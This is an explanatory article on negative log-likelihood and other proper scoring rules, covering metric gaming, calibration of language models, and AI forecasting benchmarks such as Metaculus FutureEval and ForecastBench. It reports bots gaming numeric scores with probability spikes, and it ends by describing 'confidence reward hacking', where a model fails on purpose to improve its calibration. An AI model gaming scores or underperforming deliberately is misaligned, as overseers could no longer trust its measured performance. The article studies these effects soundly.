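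The weighted interval score and the log score can disagree about which forecast was better. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one centred near 60 and the other, with less spread, near 80. The forecast centred near 60 has a slightly better log score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because its wider spread gave 190 a little more probability. The forecast centred near 80 has a better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is also better) because it was closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues think that the weighted interval score's ranking may be more useful for planning hospital beds, but that the log score may suit situations where a single misguided forecast would have very serious consequences.

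### Choosing which questions to answer

A forecaster can improve their NLL by skipping hard questions, without making better forecasts. Suppose half the questions in a contest are easy, with one answer that has a 95% chance of being correct, and half are hard, with one answer that has a 60% chance. Two forecasters know these probabilities and report them honestly, but one answers every question and the other answers only the easy ones. The table shows their scores, calculated in three ways.

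| Method | Answers everything | Skips the hard half |
|---|---|---|
| NLL (lower is better) | 0.436 | 0.199 |
| Improvement on a 50% forecast, answered questions only | 0.257 | 0.495 |
| Improvement on a 50% forecast, with zero for skipped questions | 0.257 | 0.247 |

Forecasters can improve their average log score by choosing which questions to answer. Giving skipped questions a baseline forecast's score solves this problem, because the log score is proper and forecasters therefore never expect to lose by answering. Comparing forecasters with the baseline only on the questions they answered is not enough, since they can still choose the questions on which they expect to beat it most easily.

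Not every team submits forecasts for every state. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* excluded models that had submitted less than 75% of the forecasts, which left 28 of 36. It then divided each model's typical score by that of a simple baseline on the same forecasts, so that models would not be penalized for covering places that were hard to forecast. But models still generally did better against the baseline in populous states such as Texas and California than in Alaska or Puerto Rico, so a team could have improved its result by leaving out a few small jurisdictions while meeting the 75% minimum. Comparing two models only on the forecasts that both submitted would avoid this.

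Timing can also make scores unfair to compare. Forecasting an election the night before is easier than forecasting it in January, even if the question is identical. A fair comparison needs either the same deadline for both forecasters or a score for each day that the question is open.

### Test data seen in training

Memorising a fifth of the test cases during training would lower a model's NLL from 0.50 to 0.40. This can happen by accident, because large training sets can contain copies of test questions that the developers never noticed.

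Wrong labels can help to reveal that a model had access to the test labels. If 5% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong at random, even a model that always identifies the true class has an expected NLL of at least 0.199, the entropy of the errors. On 1,000 cases, the standard error of that model's NLL would be about 0.02, so a score of 0.10 would be strong evidence of such access. Land and Bikel were suspicious of a model that matched many wrong labels for a similar reason.

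Information about the outcome can also leak in through the inputs. The 2014 Kaggle winners built one of their models on ratings of each team's strength. For earlier seasons, they used ratings from after the tournament, which reflected some of the results the model was supposed to predict. The winners recognised that this could make the model look better in tests than it was, and gave it less weight in one of their two entries. For the 2014 tournament itself, they used ratings from before the first game, so their official score did not have this flaw.

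Testing many versions of a model on the same test set and reporting only the best result makes NLL look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions, and each NLL has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 20 will be about 0.037 too low on average. Versions of one model usually make similar errors, which reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

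The most reliable protection is to score forecasts of events that have not happened yet, such as next month's basketball games or earthquakes. Contestants cannot train on the results as long as the organiser records every forecast before the outcome and allows no revisions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast may affect whether the event it predicts happens. Turtle and colleagues hope that local influenza forecasts will encourage vulnerable people to mix less when cases peak. If people respond, the forecast will have changed the number of cases it was predicting. Researchers call this performative prediction.

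Take the earlier example of a bank whose customers withdraw their money when they see a forecast that it will fail. Suppose that a published forecast of q makes the true probability of failure

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

Only a forecast of 50% proves accurate after publication. The table shows how it compares with some others.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected NLL | Expected Brier score |
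|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | infinite | 0.200 |
| 17% | 30% | 0.665 | 0.228 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 83% | 70% | 0.665 | 0.228 |
| 100% | 80% | infinite | 0.200 |

The accurate forecast has a worse expected NLL than any forecast close to it. The best forecasts are about 17% and 83%, which are both wrong but make the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about the score has no preference between them, although one makes the bank much more likely to fail than the other. The Brier score encourages a larger distortion, since its best forecasts are 0% and 100%. NLL at least deters the forecaster from claiming certainty, because the penalty is infinite if the claim is wrong.

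The incentive is visible in the slope of the expected log score, which now has an extra term:

[q − f(q)] / [q(1 − q)] + f′(q) ln[(1 − q)/q]

The first part is the slope from the proof of properness, and it is zero when the forecast matches the resulting probability. The second part comes from the forecast's influence on the outcome. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast doesn't change the outcome's probability or if the forecast is 50%. In the bank example it is zero at 50%, but the penalty peaks there, so moving the forecast in either direction lowers it.

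Warnings that lead people to take precautions have the opposite effect. If a forecast of q lowers the chance of an epidemic to 0.5 − 0.4q, the accurate forecast is 36%, but reporting about 39% gives the best expected NLL. The forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate the danger slightly because a stronger warning makes the epidemic less likely, and therefore easier to predict.

Sealing forecasts until the outcome is known removes this incentive but makes them useless as warnings. An organiser could instead publish a random selection of the forecasts and score only the others. Forecasters would not know in advance which ones would be published, and a forecast that nobody sees cannot affect the outcome that determines its score. A forecaster could still influence events in other ways, such as by withdrawing their own money from the bank.

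## What changes when the outcome is a continuous quantity?

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature covers a continuous range of values, and the probability of any exact value is zero. The log score therefore uses the forecast's probability density, which is probability per unit of the outcome. If the density at y is f(y), the probability of an outcome within a short interval of width w around y is about f(y) × w. NLL is the average of −ln f(y) over the values that occurred.

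### Negative scores and changes of unit

A density can be greater than 1, so NLL can be negative. Suppose a forecast treats every length between 0 and 0.5 metres as equally likely. Its density is 2 per metre, and its NLL is −ln 2, or −0.693. In centimetres, the same forecast has a density of 0.02 and an NLL of 3.912. The change of unit alone adds ln 100, or 4.605, to the score.

Zero is therefore no longer the best possible score, and percentage improvements mean nothing. If a model lowers NLL from 0.2 to 0.1 with outcomes in metres, the reduction is 50%, but in centimetres the same change is from 4.805 to 4.705, or 2%. The difference is 0.1 nats in both units, so two models can still be compared if their forecasts use the same scale. If one model forecasts house prices and another forecasts their logarithms, the scores must be converted to a common scale first. For a price y, the density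 of ln y is y times the density of y, so NLL is lower on the log scale by the average of ln y.

*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested several metrics on artificial data with a known true distribution. On one dataset, the true distribution had an NLL of −0.897 and an ensemble of five neural networks had −0.882. The ensemble's score looks excellent by comparison, but on real data the true distribution's NLL would be unknown. As with classes, it helps to report a baseline, such as the NLL of a forecast that always uses the historical distribution.

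### The two terms of the Gaussian score

Many models output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treat the forecast as a Gaussian, or bell curve. The log score of an outcome y is then

½ ln(2π) + ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The constant ½ ln(2π) is about 0.919. The term ln σ penalises wide forecasts, and the last term penalises errors, measured in units of the predicted standard deviation. An error of 3 standard deviations adds 4.5 nats, and an error of 10 adds 50. For a single error of size e, the score is lowest when σ = e, so a σ that is too small or too large makes the score worse.

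Some authors, such as Harakeh and Waslander, leave the constant out of their formula. For their boxes with four coordinates, this lowers every score by 3.68.

The two terms penalise misjudged uncertainty very unequally. The table shows the extra expected NLL when the mean is right but the stated standard deviation is wrong.

| Stated standard deviation | Extra expected NLL |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the true value | 47.2 |
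| One third of the true value | 2.90 |
| Correct | 0 |
| Three times the true value | 0.65 |
| Ten times the true value | 1.81 |

Understating the spread by a factor of k adds about k²/2 to the average negative log-likelihood when k is large, while overstating the spread by the same factor adds only about ln k.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues produced a clear case of this by removing the middle 30% of the input range from the training data but not from the test data. The true distribution had an NLL of −1.59, while the ensemble had 36.4. If the test inputs were spread evenly and the ensemble predicted well outside the gap, its average NLL inside the gap was about 125, which corresponds to errors roughly 16 times the standard deviation it predicted. The networks widened their forecasts slightly in the gap, but not nearly enough.

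The quadratic penalty comes from the Gaussian's thin tails rather than from NLL itself. An error of ten times the scale adds 50 nats under a Gaussian, but only 8.1 under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. A modeller who chose the Gaussian only for convenience may therefore get a very large NLL because of an assumption about extreme errors that they never meant to make.

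### Spikes on rounded data

Suppose a weather station records temperatures to the nearest degree, and a forecast gives the recorded degree a probability of 0.2. A smooth forecast spreads that probability over the whole degree. A forecaster who knows about the rounding can concentrate it in a narrow spike at the whole number instead.

| Width of the spike | Density at the recorded value | NLL | Probability of the recorded degree |
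|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C (smooth) | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 |
| 0.1°C | 2 | −0.69 | 0.2 |
| 0.001°C | 200 | −5.30 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001°C | 200,000 | −12.21 | 0.2 |

Halving the width always lowers the NLL by another 0.693, even though the forecaster knows no more about the weather than before. The NLL therefore has no lower limit, and there is no best forecast.

This is consistent with the proof that the log score is proper. In *ScoringBench*, a benchmark for models that predict quantities from tables of data, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) point out that the log score is strictly proper only for distributions that have a density. Rounded data have positive probability on individual values, so their true distribution has no density.

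A forecaster can greatly lower its average NLL by exploiting a single recurring value. Suppose 1% of outcomes are exactly zero, as with daily rainfall in a wet place. The forecaster can put 1% of the probability on a spike at zero with a width of 10⁻³⁰⁰, which double-precision arithmetic can represent. Each zero then scores about −686 nats, which lowers the average NLL by almost 7 nats, while the NLL of each other outcome rises by only 0.01 nats.

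### What happened in the 2005 challenge

Contestants have used this trick. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes a contest that scored both ordinary and probabilistic predictions. In *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*, Kohonen and Suomela (2005) describe their entries for the contest's three tasks with continuous outcomes, in which they finished first, second and last.

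They came second on a dataset called Gaze. Their basic method used two of the twelve inputs and assumed the same Gaussian error for every case. But they noticed that all the training outcomes were whole numbers between 122 and 1,000, so they divided each Gaussian into six brackets and replaced the highest one with a row of peaks on the whole numbers. Each peak was 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide and had a density of 1.5 × 10¹⁰. The peaks could not be much narrower, because neighbouring double-precision numbers just below 1,000 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ apart.

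Each peak contained only 0.3% of the probability. An outcome on a peak scored −23.4, whereas a 0.3% probability has a log score of 5.8. The 29-nat gap came entirely from the width of the peak, and it would outweigh any plausible difference in skill between this forecast and a smooth one.

Their last place was on Stereopsis, a dataset where the task was to predict a distance. They assigned each case to one of ten distance groups, then forecast a narrow Gaussian within that group. This worked well for 499 of the 500 test cases, but they put the other one in the wrong group and received an enormous penalty. An error of 100 times the forecast standard deviation, for example, adds 5,000 nats to that case's loss and 10 to the average over 500 cases.

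They mistakenly treated the grouping as certain. If they had spread 1% of the probability evenly over the other nine groups, the misplaced case's loss would have been about 6.8 nats higher than a normal case's, and the loss for each of the other cases would have risen by 0.01 nats. The ranking therefore penalized a real fault in the forecast but showed almost nothing about how accurate the method usually was.

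In the Outaouais dataset, NLL did reward a better description of uncertainty. The winners had a higher mean squared error than some competitors (0.056 against 0.038) but a better NLL than the runner-up (−0.88 against −0.65). They had measured how far apart similar training cases typically were and used those distributions, which had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. They also found that nearly all the groups of similar cases contained both training and test data, and asked whether they had modelled the phenomenon or abused the dataset.

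### Scoring an interval

The simplest remedy for spikes is to score the probability of the interval that the recorded value represents. If a station records 21°C to the nearest degree, the score is

−ln [ F(21.5) − F(20.5) ]

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x. Narrowing a spike inside the interval no longer changes the score, which also cannot be negative. Smooth forecasts lose very little. For a Gaussian with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, the interval score is 1.745 and the density score is 1.737.

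The organiser should fix the intervals in advance and match them to the rounding. The intervals must not overlap, because overlap would create the incentive to exaggerate that Bracher found in the influenza contests.

Landsgesell and colleagues use a similar safeguard. Some models in their benchmark predict a set of quantiles, such as the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. If two of these quantiles are equal, the forecast contains an accidental spike. Before calculating scores that need a density, the benchmark smooths the forecast and divides it into bins of equal width, which caps the density.

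### A score that credits near misses

Kohonen and Suomela recommended that future challenges use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, instead of NLL or alongside it. As a formula, the CRPS is

∫ [ F(x) − 1(x ≥ y) ]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least as large as the outcome y and 0 otherwise. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

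average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. On its own, it would reward a forecaster for putting all the probability on the median. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws makes the score proper.

For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, so switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every score by 100 but does not change the percentage differences between scores.

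The CRPS also does not need a density, so it can score simulations directly. For example, a weather centre may issue 51 simulated temperatures instead of a curve. *Ensemble forecasts*, from the documentation for the software package scoringrules, explains that calculating a log score would require assumptions about the probabilities between those values.

The two scores can disagree about which forecast is better. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from obstacles. In 99% of cases its errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and in the other 1% a reflection causes an error of 20 cm. Two forecasts have the same mean, but the narrow one always has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the wide one always has a standard deviation of 3 cm.

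| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| NLL, ordinary cases | 1.42 | 2.07 |
| NLL, reflections | 200.9 | 24.2 |
| **NLL, all cases** | **3.41** | **2.29** |
| CRPS, ordinary cases | 0.56 cm | 0.83 cm |
| CRPS, reflections | 19.4 cm | 18.3 cm |
| **CRPS, all cases** | **0.75 cm** | **1.01 cm** |

The wide forecast has the better NLL because reflections account for 59% of the narrow forecast's total. The narrow forecast has the better CRPS, which grows only in proportion to the error. An error of 20 cm gives a CRPS of a little under 20 cm under either forecast, so the ranking depends mainly on the ordinary cases.

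### The case for the energy score

The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once by replacing the distance between two numbers with the distance between two points. In 2021, Harakeh and Waslander argued for using it to train object detectors, which predict boxes with four coordinates.

They modified three detectors, DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, to output a Gaussian for each box. They trained each one with NLL, with the energy score, and with an improper rule called direct moment matching, which compares the predicted variance with the squared error. They tested all nine versions on ordinary photographs, artificially corrupted ones, and photographs from a different dataset. For a given detector, the three versions had similar squared errors, so differences in their scores came mainly from the predicted uncertainty.

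Training with NLL made DETR and RetinaNet predict high uncertainty whether or not the box was accurate. The table shows the calibration error for box positions and the mean average precision, a measure of detection quality where higher is better.

| Detector | Calibration error, trained with NLL | Calibration error, trained with energy score | Precision, trained with NLL | Precision, trained with energy score |
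|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.0512 | 0.0068 | 37.1% | 40.0% |
| RetinaNet | 0.0242 | 0.0059 | 35.1% | 36.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0049 | 0.0051 | 37.1% | 37.3% |

Faster R-CNN gained almost nothing from the energy score. Harakeh and Waslander link this to its training boxes, fewer of which overlap poorly with the object than in DETR and RetinaNet. Under NLL, the large errors from such boxes raise the predicted uncertainty. This explanation is consistent with NLL's steep penalty for overconfident errors, but three detectors are too few to establish it.

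On ordinary photographs, DETR and RetinaNet had better NLLs for correctly located objects when trained with the energy score than when trained with NLL. For badly located objects, the NLL-trained versions did better because their high uncertainty was appropriate there. Harakeh and Waslander still preferred the energy score for training, since correctly located objects were at least twice as common.

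However, their results do not support replacing NLL in evaluation. The detectors trained with direct moment matching were the most confident, and their energy scores were close to those of detectors trained with the energy score. Only their much worse NLLs showed that they gave the true positions too little density. On shifted photographs, by contrast, the vague version of DETR had the better NLL even for correctly located objects, while the energy score showed its vagueness. Harakeh and Waslander recommend reporting both kinds of score, separately for good and bad detections.

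### How much the rankings move

Proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited test data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. *ScoringBench* shows this across many models. Its October 2026 version compares pretrained models for tabular data against decision trees and ordinary neural networks on 101 datasets, using up to 2,400 training cases per run.

The rankings changed with the score, although related scores tended to agree. Models that predicted the average outcome well could rank lower when the benchmark scored their whole distributions. EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 ranked best by CRPS, with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73. The pretrained models at the top were significantly better than baselines such as XGBoost, so the choice of score mattered most among models of similar quality. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that the small training sets may have favoured pretrained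 models.

The score used in training affected the rankings too. An older model, TabPFN-2.5, had an average CRPS rank of 18.21. This improved to 11.08 after further training on a rule that adds up log scores over all thresholds, as the CRPS does with Brier scores. The improvement was consistent across datasets, but the differences in score were often negligible. A large change in rank can therefore reflect a very small change in the forecasts when many models have similar scores.

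Switching scores does not remove every asymmetry, either. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, which showed that the log score, the CRPS, the quadratic score and the energy score all penalise overestimates and underestimates unequally. Landsgesell and colleagues recommend reporting several proper scores and, for high-risk uses, choosing or designing one that reflects the harm different errors cause. They suggest a CRPS with extra weight on extreme values when errors there are especially harmful.

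### When NLL is still the better choice

NLL is most useful when rare, large errors matter and the forecaster has deliberately modelled their probability. In the robot example, neither forecast described the reflections properly. A better one would give 99% of the probability to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm and 1% to one with a standard deviation of 20 cm. This lowers the NLL from 3.41 for the narrow forecast to 1.50. The CRPS improves only from 0.7529 cm to 0.7522 cm, a difference of 0.1% that an ordinary test would probably miss.

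NLL can also show that a forecast has the wrong shape. On another of their artificial datasets, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues generated outcomes that fell near one of two values, with equal probability. The ensemble predicted a single wide hump between them and had an NLL of 0.81. A more flexible model that learned both humps had an NLL of −0.65, which means it gave the actual outcomes more than four times as much density on average. The ensemble still scored as nearly perfect on a measure of how well stated uncertainty tracked the size of the errors.

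These advantages depend on a trustworthy density. The outcomes must be recorded finely enough that no value recurs, or the evaluator must score intervals. The tails should also reflect evidence about large errors. If one model uses a Gaussian by default and another uses a Student's t distribution, a single extreme outcome can separate their scores by more than 40 nats, even if neither developer considered the tails. In that case the CRPS is a better guide to ordinary accuracy, and the developers need data on large errors before they can learn much about the risk from NLL.

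## How does the metric apply to language models and AI forecasters?

NLL can score three kinds of probability from a language model: those it assigns to each possible next token in a text, those it assigns to the possible answers to a question, and those it writes out for its own answer being correct. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another.

### Three scores for one model

When developers first train a language model, they minimise the NLL of tokens in held-out text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The NLL is the average log score of the tokens that did come next.

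Averaging over tokens makes some comparisons unfair, because models split text differently. Suppose two models each have a total NLL of 500 nats on a 1,000-character passage. The first splits it into 200 tokens and averages 2.5 nats per token, while the second splits it into 250 and averages 2.0. They predicted the passage equally well, and dividing by the number of characters would give both 0.5 nats per character.

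For a question with fixed answer options, one can rescale the probabilities that the model gives to the options so that they add up to 1, then calculate the log score of the correct one. Rescaling can change the score a lot. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.02, the other letters a combined 0.005, and the rest to words that might begin a sentence, the score is 0.223 with rescaling and 3.912 without it.

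A language model's stated confidence is a forecast of whether its answer is correct. At a stated confidence of 90%, the negative log-likelihood is −ln 0.9 if the answer is right and −ln 0.1 if it is wrong.

The table shows an invented model's scores on the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| What is scored | Probability given to what happened | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| The token "Canberra" in a held-out sentence | 0.40 | 0.916 |
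| The option "Canberra", when Sydney has 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10 before rescaling | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| The reply "Sydney", with a stated confidence of 90% | 0.10 | 2.303 |

A low NLL on text doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is honest. One reason is that NLL is strictly proper for predicting what the text says, which may be false. If 30% of the sentences that name Australia's capital get it wrong, a model that sees only the start of such a sentence gets the best expected score by giving the wrong cities a total probability of 30%, even if the rest of its training data makes it clear that the capital is Canberra.

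Claims of fact also make up a small part of most text. Suppose one token in a 500-token article carries the important claim, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5. The article's average NLL per token rises by only 0.008, which slightly better predictions of punctuation could offset.

A model's stated confidence is also text, so a model can predict very accurately that people write "I'm 90% sure" in a certain context without being right 90% of the time when it writes the same words. Measuring how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy requires collecting its answers, checking them, and scoring the confidence it stated for each.

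### Confidence after post-training

After the first stage of training, developers use post-training to teach a model to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and an algorithm makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For problems with checkable solutions, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives the same 0 as one given with 20% confidence.

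Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested how different rewards affect stated confidence. They trained three small open models, with roughly two to four billion parameters, to give an answer and a confidence together. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the model rewarded only for correctness was the most overconfident. A model whose reward penalised overconfidence lightly was slightly less overconfident, and two models with stronger penalties, one of them based on the Brier score, were well calibrated. The other datasets showed a similar trend, except for one model that often failed to follow the required answer format, which distorted its accuracy.

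This fits the earlier finding that training models to follow instructions and please human raters harms calibration. But the harm comes from particular rewards. Experiments with forecasting models have shown that reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward is a proper score.

### How Metaculus builds its scores

Forecasts of future events are a natural use of NLL for AI systems, since the outcomes cannot appear in the training data. Metaculus bases all its current scores on the log score. It found that people were confused by a score that is never above zero, so it rescales it. For a question with N possible answers, its Baseline score is equivalent to

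100 × (1 + ln p / ln N)

where p is the probability given to the answer that turned out to be correct. An even split scores 0 and certainty in the correct answer scores 100. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not. This rescaling keeps the score strictly proper.

Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so the worst possible Baseline score is −897. For continuous quantities, it adds a uniform 0.01 to every forecast density and caps the density's height.

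The Peer score adjusts for difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the others, where higher is better. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 50% for an event that happens, their Peer scores are about 38, −5 and −33, using natural logarithms.

| Forecast | NLL | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | +37.9 |
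| 60% | 0.511 | −5.3 |
| 50% | 0.693 | −32.6 |

Peer scores always add up to zero, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average, whether the question was easy or hard.

People can update their forecasts while a question is open, and Metaculus averages the score over time. The average covers the whole period the question was due to stay open, and the score counts as zero for any time left after an early resolution. For example, a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve to Yes early, but to No only at the end. If the average stopped at resolution, early forecasts would count for more when the answer was Yes. Forecasters could exploit this by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

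### Professionals against bots

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting systems, or bots. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, people it chose for their record on the site. If a question resolves to Yes, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's forecast / professional team's forecast)

This is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, so its average also shows how much more probability one team gave to the actual outcomes.

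In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. It chose the bot team's members by their results on other questions, so that luck on the 99 would not affect the choice. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

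Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score for the following season alongside the earlier ones.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | Extra probability the professionals gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
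| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points per question is only 0.0026 nats and was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is consistent with either team being about 6 points better and does not establish that they are equal. The gap has clearly narrowed since mid-2025, although the questions changed each season.

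How far the bots trail the professionals also depends on which bots are in the team. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. When he ranked bots and professionals individually, the professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

Metaculus has had to deal with two weaknesses of the log score in these tournaments. Some bot makers placed narrow spikes on whole numbers in their numeric forecasts, the trick that worked in the 2005 challenge. The spikes gave bots an advantage unrelated to skill, because bots submit forecasts through software while people must draw theirs on a screen. Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete format when it discovers the problem. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range. This prevents extremely bad scores,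 but it also spares bots the penalty for their worst forecasts. An NLL that leaves out the rejected forecasts is therefore a poor measure of how badly an unsupervised bot could fail.

### A benchmark that uses the Brier score

ForecastBench, another benchmark for AI forecasters, uses a version of the Brier score instead. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define its main metric, the Brier Index, as

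(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A perfect forecaster scores 100% on the index, and one who always says 50% scores 50%. When the index was introduced, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. Those figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.086 and 0.103. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark also adjusts for question difficulty.

Because of the square root, the index for a single yes-or-no question is 100% minus the absolute error, which is an improper score because it rewards exaggerated confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged this after a reader pointed it out, but explained that it does not affect the ranking. When the Brier scores are averaged before taking the square root, the forecaster with the lower average always has the higher index. Averaging a separate index for each question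 would reward exaggeration again.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute collected the human forecasts in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to extend them to newer questions, but this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison is more direct because its professionals answered the same questions as the bots at nearly the same time, though it covers far fewer questions. Both comparisons found a small gap, which suggests that the result does not depend on the choice between the log and Brier scores.

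These results cover questions that resolve one way or the other. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on such questions, but that nobody has shown the same for conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these. NLL can grade a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true, so most of the forecasts that would guide a choice between policies are never scored. Researchers can get round this by using a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Alexander reports that the institute is trying this with Freeciv, a civilisation-building game.

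Forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one, so the forecast has a log score of 3.00. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in twenty events given a 5% chance will happen. But Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and consistent errors in one direction are better evidence of bias than one large penalty.

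### Training a forecaster on its score

A proper score can grade forecasts and can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Turtel and colleagues used this method to train five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, each with a different proper scoring rule. They built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, kept 965 for testing, and trained on the rest. For each question, the model received summaries of news articles from before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and wrote a probability. They took the outcome from later articles.

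During training, the model produced eight forecasts for each question. Training made the model more likely to produce forecasts that scored better than the average of the eight, and less likely to produce those that scored worse. Some versions of this method also divide each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it would make the size of the learning signal depend on which forecasts were in the group.

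Dividing by the standard deviation could make training favour overconfident forecasts. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and that the model writes only two forecasts for each question, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.126 nats above the pair's average. If not, it scores 0.549 below. Over many questions, it averages 0.077 below, so without the division training favours 70%. With only two forecasts, the division turns every score above the average into +1 and every score below it into −1. The 90% forecast then averages +0.4, because it scores higher 70% of the time, and training favours 90%. The log score is still proper, but the division removes the extra penalty for a confident mistake.

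The five rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from the beta family described earlier. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts most on thresholds near 0.5. The table shows the results, with the sign of the log score reversed so that lower is better.

| Reward | NLL | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
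| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No further training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The log-trained model had the best NLL and ECE, and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUROC. All five had significantly better Brier scores than the original model. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would give an NLL of 0.598. The original model's NLL was 0.039 nats lower than this and the log-trained model's was 0.084 nats lower, so training on the log score more than doubled the model's advantage over the base rate.

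The gap between the log-trained and Brier-trained models is much smaller, and each row of the table comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained both again with three random seeds each. All three log-trained models had a better NLL than all three Brier-trained ones, though the closest pair differed by only 0.001. The average ECE was 0.043 for the log-trained models and 0.066 for the Brier-trained ones. The Brier-trained models no longer had the better Brier score, averaging 0.1662 against 0.1651, and the average AUROCs were identical. The advantage of training on the log score therefore looks more repeatable for NLL than for the other metrics, but three runs of each is a small sample.

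The training also clipped all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. This reduced the contrast, and it means the experiment does not show how the unlimited penalty would behave as a reward.

The log-trained and Brier-trained models seem to make different errors. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each model's improvement came from reducing bias (a tendency to forecast too high or too low), reducing noise (variation unrelated to the outcome), and using more information about the outcome. The log-trained model gained more from reduced noise, and the Brier-trained model gained more from information. This difference persisted when the researchers repeated the training.

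Combining forecasts cancels some of the noise in them. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts for each question, the Brier-trained model from the main comparison overtook the log-trained one, with an NLL of 0.5029 against 0.5050. Someone who can run a model several times may therefore prefer a different training reward from someone who acts on a single forecast, even if both judge the result by NLL. Part of the difference may come from the length of the reasoning, since the Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as many tokens per forecast.

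### When a wrong answer earns more

These forecasting models could not influence the events they predicted, but a model that answers questions chooses its own answer and so influences whether it is right. It can therefore improve its calibration by failing on purpose, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking.

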